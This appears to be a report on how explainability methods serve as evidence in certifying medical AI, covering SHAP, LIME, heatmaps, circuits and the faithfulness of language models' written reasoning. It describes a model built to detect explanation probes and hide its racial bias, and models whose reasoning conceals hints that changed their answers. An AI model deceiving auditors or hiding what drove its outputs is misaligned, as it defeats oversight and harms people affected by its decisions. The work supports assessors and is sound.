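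Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, apply SHAP to a model that predicts heart disease. For one patient, the type of chest pain lowered the predicted probability by 15 percentage points and a feature of the heart tracing raised it by 14. With the other inputs included, the prediction was 19 points below the average. Each result describes one output, but plotting the credits for every patient gives a rough picture of the whole model. In certification, SHAP can reveal that a model uses an input it shouldn't, such as a patient's ID number, but it can't establish that the prediction is right or that an input with a high credit causes the disease.

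Fresz and colleagues interviewed certification and explainability experts and found that practitioners often use SHAP because it is free and easy to run. Finding SHAP results in a file is therefore not evidence that the developer considered which question needed answering.

#### LIME

LIME takes a different route to the same kind of result by imitating the model in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. For an image, the software divides the picture into patches, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple formula that adds up one number for each patch still visible. The fit minimises:

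Σ closeness of the copy × (model's output − formula's output)²

The method gives more weight to copies that resemble the original and limits the number of patches to keep the formula short. The explanation consists of the formula's numbers for the patches.

The result depends on how far the neighbourhood extends. Suppose a model's predicted risk stays at 10% up to the age of 60 and then rises by two points a year. For a patient of 65, a line fitted to ages 62 to 68 rises by two points a year, which is correct. A line fitted evenly to ages 45 to 85 rises by about 1.4 points a year, a rate that is wrong at every age. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the software can measure how well the formula matches the model on the altered copies. An assessor should ask for that figure with every LIME result.

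LIME's explanations can't show some patterns at all. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so no set of patches explains the label. If the CT tool had learned to associate the overall graininess of one hospital's scans with cancer, LIME would miss it for the same reason.

But LIME can expose errors that don't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test posts had the same pattern, so relying on these words didn't lower the program's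 measured accuracy.

A LIME result covers one output and cases close to it. One bad explanation can be reason for an assessor to stop and investigate. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest explaining a varied set of cases to get a view of the whole model, but those cases are still a sample.

#### Heatmaps

Neural networks allow a faster calculation, because software with access to the weights can work out, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This rate of change is the gradient, and the simplest heatmap colours each pixel by its gradient. Such a heatmap can leave out the most important part of the image. If the CT tool already gives a nodule a cancer score close to the maximum, making the nodule slightly brighter or darker may not change the score, so the nodule stays blank on the map even though removing it would reverse the result.

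Integrated gradients, a later method, reduces this problem. The software starts from a reference image, often a black one, and changes it in small steps into the scan. It adds up each pixel's gradients along the way and scales the total by how much that pixel's brightness changed. If the reference is black, a pixel that is also black in the scan doesn't change, so its credit is zero. Air looks black on a CT scan, so a network could recognise emphysema, which enlarges air spaces in the lungs, by its dark areas. A heatmap made with a black reference would leave the darkest of these areas blank.

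Grad-CAM, introduced by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on a late stage of the network instead of the pixels. By that stage, the network has turned the image into a stack of small grids, each recording where some learned pattern occurs. The software averages the gradient of the score over each grid to get that grid's weight, and then combines the grids:

heat at a position = the larger of 0 and Σ (weight of grid × value of grid at that position)

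Grad-CAM stretches a grid of values over the original image. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grids measured 14 by 14. On a CT slice 35 centimetres across, each cell would cover 2.5 centimetres, so a red area could not show whether the tool had responded to an eight-millimetre nodule or to a blood vessel next to it. Grad-CAM also replaces negative values with zero, which removes the evidence against cancer. An assessor may want to see that evidence when a tool has missed a tumour.

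Each of these heatmaps describes a single output. It can reveal that a network relied on something irrelevant, such as the snow in photographs that led one program to mistake dogs for wolves. But a red area over the nodule doesn't show that the network used the features that make the nodule suspicious.

### What would have changed the result?

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have produced a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. To find such a change, software leaves the model as it is and adjusts the case x until it finds an altered case x′ that minimises:

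λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered case, y′ is the desired output, and d measures how far the altered case is from the original. The software raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

The choice of distance measure affects the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, and looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. When they measured distance without scaling the inputs, the software mostly changed the earlier grades, sometimes to impossible values, because exam scores cover a much wider range and changing them counted as a bigger step. Dividing each change by how much that input normally varies made the software change the exam scores instead.

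Under both distances, the counterfactuals for the two Black students among the five examples also changed their race to white. This is direct evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students didn't change their race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this doesn't show race was irrelevant to their predictions, because a counterfactual shows only one way to change the result. An assessor can therefore use counterfactuals to prove that a model depends on an input, but not that it doesn't.

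In images, the smallest change that reverses a result is often faint noise that means nothing to a doctor, so many researchers use a second AI model to draw a realistic alternative. For example, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes a method that adds signs of disease to a picture of a healthy retina while preserving the patient's blood vessels and optic disc. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that this explains one opaque model with another. If the new picture shows a typical lesion, that may be because the classifier responds to it or because the drawing model has learned to draw lesions.

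Their alternative needs no second model. For a brain scan classified as healthy, the software finds the most similar scan classified as showing a tumour. It has already covered up parts of that scan to find a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the "tumour" result. It then picks a small rectangle in the healthy scan and moves the pixel values there, step by step, towards the values in that set. If the classification doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle. In Kelly and colleagues' tests on 560 brain images and 277 skin images, the method changed classifications while staying closer to the originals than methods with a drawing model did. It also produces the same result every time, so a second assessor can reproduce it.

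The altered scan in a counterfactual explanation may not look like a tumour, which is useful in an audit. If a grey smudge is enough to change the system's output from "healthy" to "tumour", the assessor has found a weakness that a realistic image would not have revealed. Each counterfactual applies to only one output and can't show how often such smudges occur in real scans.

A developer can extend the question to the whole model by changing one input for every patient. To make a partial dependence plot, the developer sets everyone's age to 50, averages the predictions, and repeats this for 51, 52 and so on. Averaging can hide opposite effects. If a higher dose raises the predicted risk by ten points for half the patients and lowers it by ten for the rest, the plot is flat. Padmanabhan and colleagues also describe a version with a separate line for each patient, which would show the two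 groups.

### Which human concepts does it use?

A heatmap can mark a nodule without showing whether its shape, texture or brightness mattered. Concept-based methods start from an idea a person already has, such as "spiky edge", and measure how strongly the network's output responds to it. Kim and colleagues proposed the best-known version in 2017, and Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues summarise it in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020).

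For the CT tool, the developer would collect scans of nodules with and without spiky edges, run the network on both sets and record the signals at one of its inner layers. A simple classifier then finds the direction in which the signals of the two sets differ. This direction, called the concept activation vector, represents "spiky edge" inside the network. The developer shifts the signals from a new scan slightly in that direction and checks whether the cancer score rises. If it rises for 85 of 100 cancer scans, the network generally treats spiky edges as a sign of cancer. If a shift towards "scanner from hospital X" has a similar effect, the network is wrongly treating the scanner as a sign of cancer too.

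One nudge describes a single output, but the count over many scans shows how the model behaves for a whole class of cases. This evidence is useful for certification because it is in terms that a radiologist can judge. However, it covers only the concepts that somebody thought to test, and it depends on the example scans. If most of the spiky nodules came from one scanner, the direction may partly represent the scanner, and the 85% would be misleading. An assessor should check the source of the examples as carefully as the source of a test set.

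### Which parts of the network do the work?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network from its actual computations. Fresz and colleagues describe it as a bottom-up approach that often links circuits (groups of connected parts) to particular behaviours.

A common way to find a circuit is to copy signals from one run of the network into another. Suppose the CT tool scores a scan at 0.9, but at 0.1 after a researcher digitally erases the nodule. The researcher runs the erased version again but replaces one component's signals with those it produced for the original scan. If the score rises to 0.7, that component alone restores three quarters of the difference. If the score doesn't change, the component probably plays little part. After repeating this for many components, the researcher switches off everything outside the suspected circuit and checks whether the network still tells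 the two scans apart.

The result describes one behaviour across the cases tested, rather than a single output or the whole model. Obtaining it requires access to the network's internals and a great deal of skilled work. It could establish that the tool's response to nodules runs through certain components, and an assessor could then check whether the same components also respond to something harmless, such as a blood vessel seen end-on. But it could not rule out other routes to the same output, because networks often contain backup routes that matter only when the main one fails, and an unusual scan may trigger a route that none of the test cases used.

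### Can I follow the whole calculation?

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation method. Padmanabhan and colleagues list regression formulas, decision trees and rule lists as examples and compare them to clinical scoring systems. A fuller version of the scoring table for lung nodules might look like this:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Nodule wider than 8 mm | 3 |
| Patient older than 65 | 2 |
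| Spiky edge | 2 |
| Smoked for 20 years or more | 1 |

A patient who scores five or more needs further tests. For example, a 70-year-old non-smoker with a smooth 10 mm nodule scores five. Seven of the 16 possible combinations of findings reach this threshold, and an assessor can check all 16 in a few minutes.

The table has a serious fault: it treats all nodules above eight millimetres alike. A 60-year-old who has smoked for 30 years and has a smooth nodule three centimetres wide scores only four, though a doctor would want to investigate a nodule of that size immediately. The developer's test set might contain no such patient, but the assessor can find the fault without running any tests.

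The table describes the whole model, so an assessor can read from it exactly what the model will do with any combination of findings. Checking that the points are right still takes patient data. Interpretability also has limits. Beaudouin and colleagues point out that people need shortcuts to explain a decision tree with hundreds or thousands of branches, even though each step is simple. And if a neural network decides whether an edge is spiky, one of the table's inputs comes from an opaque model, and the assessor has to examine that network as well.

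### What reasons and sources come with the answer?

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. They generate text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can therefore influence the answer, but reasons it gives afterwards, when a user asks for them, can't. The model generates both in the same way as any other text. They are not a record of the arithmetic inside the network, and they may leave out something that affected the answer.

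An assessor can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by editing that reasoning. Suppose a model calculates a child's dose at 15 milligrams per kilogram, and its reasoning gives the child's weight as 20 kilograms and the dose as 300 milligrams. The assessor changes the weight in the reasoning to 30 kilograms, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the dose becomes 450 milligrams, the model used that step. If it stays at 300, the figure probably came from somewhere else, such as the original question. The assessor needs the full reasoning for this test, but some developers display only a summary.

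AI systems produce citations in two ways. A system like SmartGuideline first searches a database for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, and the model then writes an answer that cites them. A model without such a search can generate a reference from patterns in its training data, and the document may not exist. In both cases, a checker has to establish that the source exists, supports the sentence and applies to the patient. The last check is easy to overlook. For example, a model may correctly quote a guideline's standard dose but omit the next paragraph, which halves the dose for patients with kidney disease.

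Reasoning and citations describe one output at a time. A correct citation can show that guidance supports an answer, but not that the model would have answered differently under different guidance. A developer can test that by replacing the cited passage with an altered one and running the question again. For many clinical uses the citation is more valuable than this test, because a clinician can open the guideline and check the answer without knowing anything about the model.

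### Choosing an explanation

Beaudouin and colleagues argue that the right explanation depends on its audience, the harm the system could do, the law and the practical needs of the people operating it. They illustrate the role of audience with a partly self-driving car approaching a cyclist. The driver only needs to know, immediately, that the car hasn't detected the cyclist. An engineer investigating a crash needs a detailed record of every subsystem, which would be useless to the driver.

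The more harm a system could do, the more effort it is worth spending to explain it. Beaudouin and colleagues count seven kinds of cost, including lower accuracy, the storage of records and the loss of trade secrets, and would require an explanation only where its benefits to society exceed these costs. Many of the costs are hard to quantify, so the comparison is more useful as a list of things to consider than as a calculation. It still explains why a system that recommends television series needs less explanation than one that could kill someone.

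The law can rule out some methods or even some models. US banking rules require a lender to give the principal reasons for refusing a loan, and a developer might meet that requirement with feature attribution. French law on government algorithms goes further and requires authorities to disclose, on request, the parameters behind an individual decision and their weights. An authority can easily meet this requirement with a scoring table, but Beaudouin and colleagues consider it difficult to meet with a neural network for images unless the authority adds an explanation tool.

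Operational needs include safety certification, and they can conflict with other laws. Automated passport gates in Europe should generally not store travellers' images or the reasons for a failed match, because data protection law limits what they may keep. A traveller turned away by a gate may therefore never find out why. Beaudouin and colleagues add that the missing records make it harder to test whether the gates fail more often for people with certain skin colours. An assessor who needs that evidence has to arrange to get it before approval, for example through a trial with volunteers who agree to let the operator keep their images.

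## How reliable explanations are as evidence

A developer can run any of these methods correctly and still file an explanation that misleads the assessor. Before relying on one, the assessor should check three properties:

- Faithfulness: the explanation describes what the model computed and doesn't merely sound plausible.
- Stability: the explanation stays much the same when a competent person makes a different but reasonable choice of method, or when the input changes in a way that shouldn't matter.
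- Resistance to steering: the company under assessment could not have selected or engineered the explanation to suit itself.

An explanation can have one of these properties without the others. If the CT tool's software drew a red circle around the brightest spot on every scan, whatever the network had computed, the circles would be stable but wouldn't describe the network.

### Heatmaps that ignore the model

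A simple way to test faithfulness is to break the model and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. This destroyed what the network had learned, so any heatmap that depended on that learning should have changed. Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network) did not, even when it was combined with Grad-CAM.

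The methods that failed behaved much like edge detectors, which trace the outlines in a picture without using any model. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird", and the outline of a nodule on a chest scan would look just as convincing.

In the integrated gradients pictures, people could still make out the bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the information about which pixels counted for or against the label was scrambled almost immediately. A numerical comparison revealed this change, which someone glancing at the pictures could have missed.

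Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but were no more accurate than chance on new ones, and guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. If a heatmap for the CT tool looked the same after someone retrained the tool on randomly assigned diagnoses, the heatmap could not explain how the tool links scans to cancer.

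The check on weights takes little effort, because the developer only has to run the heatmap software on a scrambled copy of the network. The developer can reject a method that fails, but a pass shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights in some way. To find out whether the red area raised the score, the developer has to alter that area and measure how the score changes.

### Methods that disagree

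Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same output, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on tables, text and images. One of their measures was:

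feature agreement = number of inputs in both top-k lists ÷ k

If two methods each list their five most important inputs and the lists share three, the agreement is 60%. Stricter measures also require the shared inputs to have the same rank or to push the output in the same direction.

One network used seven facts about a defendant to predict whether COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, had rated that person high or low risk. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of explanation methods, the two methods tended to rank the facts' importance in opposite orders for some defendants. On a network that sorted news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored the same patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. But when integrated gradients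 and another gradient method scored individual pixels, the correlation was 0.001.

The methods answer somewhat different questions, so these disagreements don't prove that any of them is wrong. But an assessor who receives a single SHAP chart can't tell whether LIME would have supported the same conclusion. Practitioners also have no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed people such conflicts, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or gave no way to decide.

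Agreement between explanation methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a developer can train a model to produce it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a training method that lets a developer control how much the explanations disagree. If a company has trained its model this way, matching LIME and SHAP charts partly reflect that training and don't independently confirm each other.

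### Explanations from an interested party

A company can go further and build a model that deceives the explanation software. LIME and SHAP both rely on altered versions of a case, which often look unlike any real one. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, trained a program to spot the altered cases and used it to switch between two models:

- if the case looks real, output the biased model's answer
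- if the case looks altered, output a harmless model's answer

In one experiment with records of 6,172 criminal defendants, the biased model rated every African American defendant as high risk and everyone else as low risk. The harmless model used only invented features that had no connection with race. Slack and colleagues report that LIME and SHAP, run with standard software, did not flag race as important for any of the test cases. The combined model still discriminated against real defendants, so anyone who compared its ratings by race would have seen the bias immediately.

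Companies don't have to cheat to get an explanation they like, as Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may contest it. The bank has four choices that affect the explanation, and it can defend almost any option:

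- the explanation method
- the method's settings, such as the size of LIME's neighbourhood
- the model itself, because equally accurate models can have different explanations
- the reference data, which supply SHAP's stand-in values

Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the same diabetes data. The models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when both made the same prediction for a patient. Bordt and colleagues also found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each applicant in a standard credit dataset. A bank could truthfully tell an applicant that a larger deposit would have changed the result without mentioning that a different age would have changed it too.

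An outside examiner has little basis for objecting to the bank's explanations, because there is no correct explanation to compare them with. An examiner with full access to the code and data could confirm that the bank ran SHAP properly, but not that SHAP with those settings was the right choice. The examiner has to be able to query the model even to confirm that the explanations belong to it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly for discrimination or other faults.

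Certification falls somewhere between the two settings. The maker of the CT tool wants it to work, but it also wants a certificate, and it chooses most of what goes into the file. Bordt and colleagues' argument is therefore a good reason to give little weight to explanations a manufacturer offers as reassurance, but it applies less to explanations the assessor produces. They accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods, and they care mainly about who designs and runs the tests.

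The advice to ignore the explanations also has a drawback, because direct testing works best when the assessor already suspects something. Few people would have thought to test whether a program that sorts posts about religion relies on the word "Posting" before LIME showed that it did. An explanation that counts against the manufacturer is also more credible than one in its favour. If a heatmap in the file shows the CT tool responding to a text label in the corner of the scan, the company had no reason to invent that, and the assessor can confirm it by covering the label.

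### Circuit explanations as evidence under the AI Act

Mechanistic interpretability examines the network's own computations, so it might seem to avoid these problems. The AI Act requires the file for a high-risk system to describe the system's general logic, and a developer could try to meet that requirement by describing a circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether two competent analysts studying the same model with the same software would file the same statement.

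The model was GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model. It had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Its components have 32,491 connections between them, and each circuit is a subset of these connections.

An analyst looking for the circuit has to make seven choices, including how to score each connection and how to switch it off. Mahale took every option from published software and fixed the plan before the main run. The plan had 18,480 combinations of options, but one scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of those, 7,561 produced a circuit that passed the cut-off for inclusion and 8,279 did not.

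A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement for the file. Each statement gave the part of the network that mattered most (early, middle or late layers) and how widely the circuit spread (sparse, moderate or distributed). All nine possible statements occurred.

#### The flip rate and the filing criterion

The flip rate is the chance that two different combinations of options, picked at random, lead to different statements:

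flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) ÷ [N(N − 1)]

N is the number of combinations that produced a circuit, n is the number that led to a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. For example, if six of ten analysts write "early layers" and the other four write "late layers", the flip rate is 1 − (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) ÷ (10 × 9), or about 53%.

For GPT-2 small, the flip rate was 73.2%. With nine possible statements, it could hardly have exceeded 89%. The most common statement, which came from 41.1% of the combinations, was that the behaviour depended mainly on early layers and was widely spread. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it depended mainly on late layers and was sparse, which contradicts the first.

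Mahale proposes that a company may file a statement only if the share of combinations supporting it is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerance for disagreement. The most common statement fails at tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, which require support from 95%, 90% and 80% of combinations. Less detailed statements also fail. The simplest statement for a person affected by a decision has only two possible versions, yet it differs in 39.5% of pairs.

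The criterion is useful because the regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct. But the company draws up the list of reasonable options, and it could leave out the ones that lead to a different statement. Mahale requires a citation for every option on the list, but this doesn't prevent omissions. To keep the company from steering the result, an assessor or a standards body would have to set the list. Even then, 95% agreement would show that a statement is stable, but the statement could still be false.

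#### What the controls show

A standards body might hope to solve the problem by making everyone use the same option for one of the choices. Mahale calculated how much each rule of this kind would help:

| Choice that everyone makes the same way | Options | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure a circuit's performance | 4 | 59.4% |
| How to switch off a connection | 7 | 70.1% |
| How to score a connection's importance | 6 | 70.2% |
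| Cut-off for including connections | 3 | 70.7% |
| Which altered sentences to compare with | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the test sentences | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of test sentences | 5 | 73.1% |

The circuits' size mattered more than any of these choices. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate fell to 27.5%, and to 27.1% when the statement also left out how widely the circuit spread. Both rates are above the 20% that Mahale had set in advance as the threshold for instability. Random sets of connections of the same size had a flip rate of 42.3%, so the circuits do contain information about the model, although they had looked less stable than random sets before the adjustment for size.

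Both the 73.2% and the 27.5% depend heavily on the mix of circuit sizes. Every circuit with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, but so did every random set that large, so their agreement is little evidence about the model. These circuits make up most of the 41.1% that led to the most common statement. Another 2,492 circuits had only ten connections. The smallest circuits chose correctly between the two names in about 51% of the examples, little better than chance, so a careful analyst would have good reason not to file one. Between 100 and 2,000 connections, the flip rate at a given size ranged from 43% to 58%. That range is probably a better guide to how often careful analysts would disagree than either the 73.2% or the 27.5%.

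The typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of its connections. One objection is that such different circuits may still carry out the same computation, in which case it wouldn't matter which one an analyst found. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs got the same examples right. They matched on 60% of examples, barely more than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.015), so the circuits were not interchangeable.

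The study covers one small model and one task, using the options in a single software library. Mahale had planned to repeat it on a second model but had not done so when the paper appeared in August 2026. Larger models have more components, and it isn't clear whether that would raise or lower the flip rate. The results justify asking any developer who files a circuit what other reasonable settings would have produced, but they don't show how unstable circuits are in a modern clinical product.

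### Small changes to the input

A typing error that leaves a model's answer unchanged should normally leave its explanation unchanged too. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on six language models that sorted film reviews and news articles into categories. To explain a result, the researchers removed one word at a time and measured how far the model's confidence fell. The word whose removal caused the largest drop counted as the main reason. They then made small edits to the text, such as swapping letters, deleting words or translating it into German and back, and checked whether the same word was still the main reason.

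Across 64,800 comparisons, the main reason changed in 47% of cases for two small, older models and in 12.5% for four larger, newer ones. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, had the lowest rate, at 8.3%. The small models almost always kept the same category after an edit, but the main reason still changed in nearly half of those cases. A developer could therefore truthfully report that typing errors rarely change a model's answers, without mentioning that they often change its explanations.

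Deleting words changed the main reason in 83% of cases for the small models and 20% for the larger ones, while replacing words with synonyms or translating the text into another language and back changed it in at most 3% of cases for both groups. Some of the changes caused by deletion were unavoidable. Each deletion removed 5%, 10% or 20% of the words, so if the words were chosen at random, roughly one deletion in nine would have removed the main reason itself.

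The larger models' advantage may also be partly an artefact. If a model is so confident that removing any single word makes no difference, all the words tie, and the researchers' rule for ties consistently picks the same one, such as the first. The explanation would then look stable but contain no information. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap remained when the category stayed the same, but this doesn't rule out ties. They also acknowledge that the newer models differ from the older ones in design as well as size, and that a stable explanation can be consistently misleading. All of them work at Workday, which sells software for personnel and finance departments, and they recommend the largest models for audits. An assessor should want evidence that the explanations are faithful before accepting that advice.

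### Written reasoning

Developers often offer a language model's written reasoning as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at recent papers that used such reasoning and found that 16 of the 42 on medical AI treated it as a way to make a model interpretable.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) says that a model's written reasoning must be both sufficient, meaning that it contains the information needed to reach the answer, and necessary, meaning that the model actually uses it. Suppose a prompt says that the doctor suspects pneumonia, and the model answers "pneumonia" for that reason alone but writes about the patient's fever and cough. The reasoning is sufficient, because fever and cough could support the answer, but it isn't necessary, because the model didn't use it.

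#### Planted hints

Researchers often test for such hidden influences by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and its reasoning ought to mention this. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier tests found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) also reports systematic unfaithfulness in three leading commercial models on medical questions.

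A keyword search in *Lie to Me* found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. If a developer discloses only the answers, the assessor misses most of the evidence that a hint had any effect.

The percentages also depend on the scoring method. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. A keyword search rated 74.4% of them faithful, a keyword search backed by a panel of language models rated 82.6% faithful, and a single stricter language model rated 69.7% faithful. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the panel method gave 97.3% and the single model 53.9%.

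The strict judge checked whether the reasoning presented the hint as a reason for the answer, while a keyword search only checks whether the hint is mentioned. A model might note that the professor favours B and then argue for B on different grounds, which would pass the keyword search but fail the strict judge's test. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the panel method and seventh under the strict judge. A developer who can choose the scoring method can therefore improve a model's faithfulness score without changing the model.

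#### Which steps matter

Even when reasoning influences the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which parts did. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in a model's solutions to maths problems:

importance of a step = chance of the same final answer after the step − chance just before it

To estimate these chances, researchers stopped the model at each point and let it continue 50 times. In one geometry problem, the model wrote at two points that it might have made an error. The two remarks looked equally important, but the first made no difference. The second led it to a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised the chance of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

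Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best performance the data allowed. Training a model for this task helped a lot with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with correct ones. An assessor who reads a convincing solution and picks out the decisive step may therefore pick the wrong one.

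A step can score zero on this measure because the model would have written something equivalent anyway, so a zero doesn't prove that the step was unnecessary. The experiments also used small models, with up to eight billion weights, and mostly maths problems.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes Afolabi and colleagues' test of medical reasoning, which comes closer to measuring whether a step is necessary. The researchers blank out one step at a time and count it as a cause only if the answer changes. This can miss reasons that appear twice. If two steps mention that the patient is pregnant, blanking out either one may not change the answer, even though the model relies on that fact.

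*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) evaluated several models on 150 questions from US medical licensing exams and found that correct answers often came with less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones. A likely explanation is that a model can answer an easy question without working through it, so the reasoning has little effect on the answer. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in maths, where solutions to easier problems less often contained a step that mattered. High accuracy on an exam is therefore no evidence that a model's stated reasons are the real ones.

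#### How much faithfulness an assessor needs

Written reasoning can be useful even if it leaves things out. Experiments in METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) suggest that it might still contain enough information for developers to monitor their models in practice. METR suggests treating the text as a scratchpad that helps the model with memory and planning, rather than as a report of its thoughts. On this view, written reasoning is better evidence about a long dose calculation, which the model may be unable to do without writing down the steps, than about a diagnosis it could make without doing so.

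METR's argument works better for finding a fault in a system than for showing that the fault didn't affect an individual answer. Suppose an irrelevant remark in patients' records changes 50 of a model's 1,000 answers, and the model's explanations reveal this in 30 of those cases. Someone who reads all the explanations will find those 30, which is more than enough to discover the problem. But the other 20 explanations won't reveal the remark's effect, so an explanation that shows no sign of it is only weak evidence that the remark didn't change that patient's answer.

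Even the search for faults can fail if training has stopped the written reasoning from reflecting the model's behaviour. *Lie to Me* cites a 2025 experiment in which models that had been rewarded in training for using hints mentioned those hints less than 2% of the time. At that rate, the reader would find at most one of the 50 cases. An assessor who wants to rely on written reasoning needs to know how the developer trained the model, and should test the model with planted hints of the kind that could occur in real records.

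### Making interpretability auditable

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, argue that the field needs shared rules for reviewing its claims. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performed the same task. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much to compare the results. An assessor given only one of the first two studies would have had no reason to doubt it.

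The guidelines they propose as a starting point are general, but an assessor could already use them to question a developer:

| Problem | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| The explanation holds only for the cases studied | Tests on new and deliberately altered cases |
| The developer shows only favourable examples | Results for a random sample, including failures |
| The method gives plausible results for any model | The same analysis on a model with random weights or shuffled labels |
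| The explanation rests on correlation alone | Experiments that switch off or change the relevant components |

Lan and colleagues also propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and failed experiments, and agree on more detailed guidelines over time. Software would trace each claim to its assumptions and warn everyone relying on the claim if an assumption turned out to be false. They acknowledge that the platform depends on users they have not yet recruited. They also advise against trusting an audit system until people have tested it in practice.

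Some researchers object that an explanation doesn't need a formal review if it lets engineers correct a model's behaviour. Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define success and check that the test cases resemble real use. Others worry that standards would hold back a young field, so the proposal limits guidelines to minimum requirements and keeps them open to revision.

Mahale's results suggest that minimum requirements may not produce consistent filings, since fixing any one choice left a flip rate of at least 59%. A standard could fix all seven choices, but analysts would then agree because they had followed the same instructions, even if those instructions were bad. The assessor would still need to test the explanation against the model. If, according to the CT tool's file, the tool's response to nodules depends on certain components, the assessor can choose new scans,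 have the developer switch those components off, and check whether the marks on the nodules disappear while the tool's other outputs stay the same.

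## How explanations affect expert judgement

A faithful explanation helps certification only if it helps the assessor judge the system more accurately. Researchers have measured whether explanations make people feel better informed, whether they make people agree with the system more often, and whether they help people detect its faults. A manufacturer can truthfully report that users feel informed and follow the system's advice, even if none of them would notice a fault.

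To measure fault detection, researchers need to test assessors on a sound system as well as a faulty one. Suppose they give 100 assessors a sound version of the CT tool and another 100 a version that responds to a text label in the corner of the scan. Without explanations, 30 assessors reject the faulty version and 10 reject the sound one. In two further groups that receive explanations, 50 reject the faulty version and 30 reject the sound one. The explanations lead to 20 more correct rejections and 20 more wrong ones, so they make assessors more suspicious but no better at telling the two versions apart.

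### What certification experts expect

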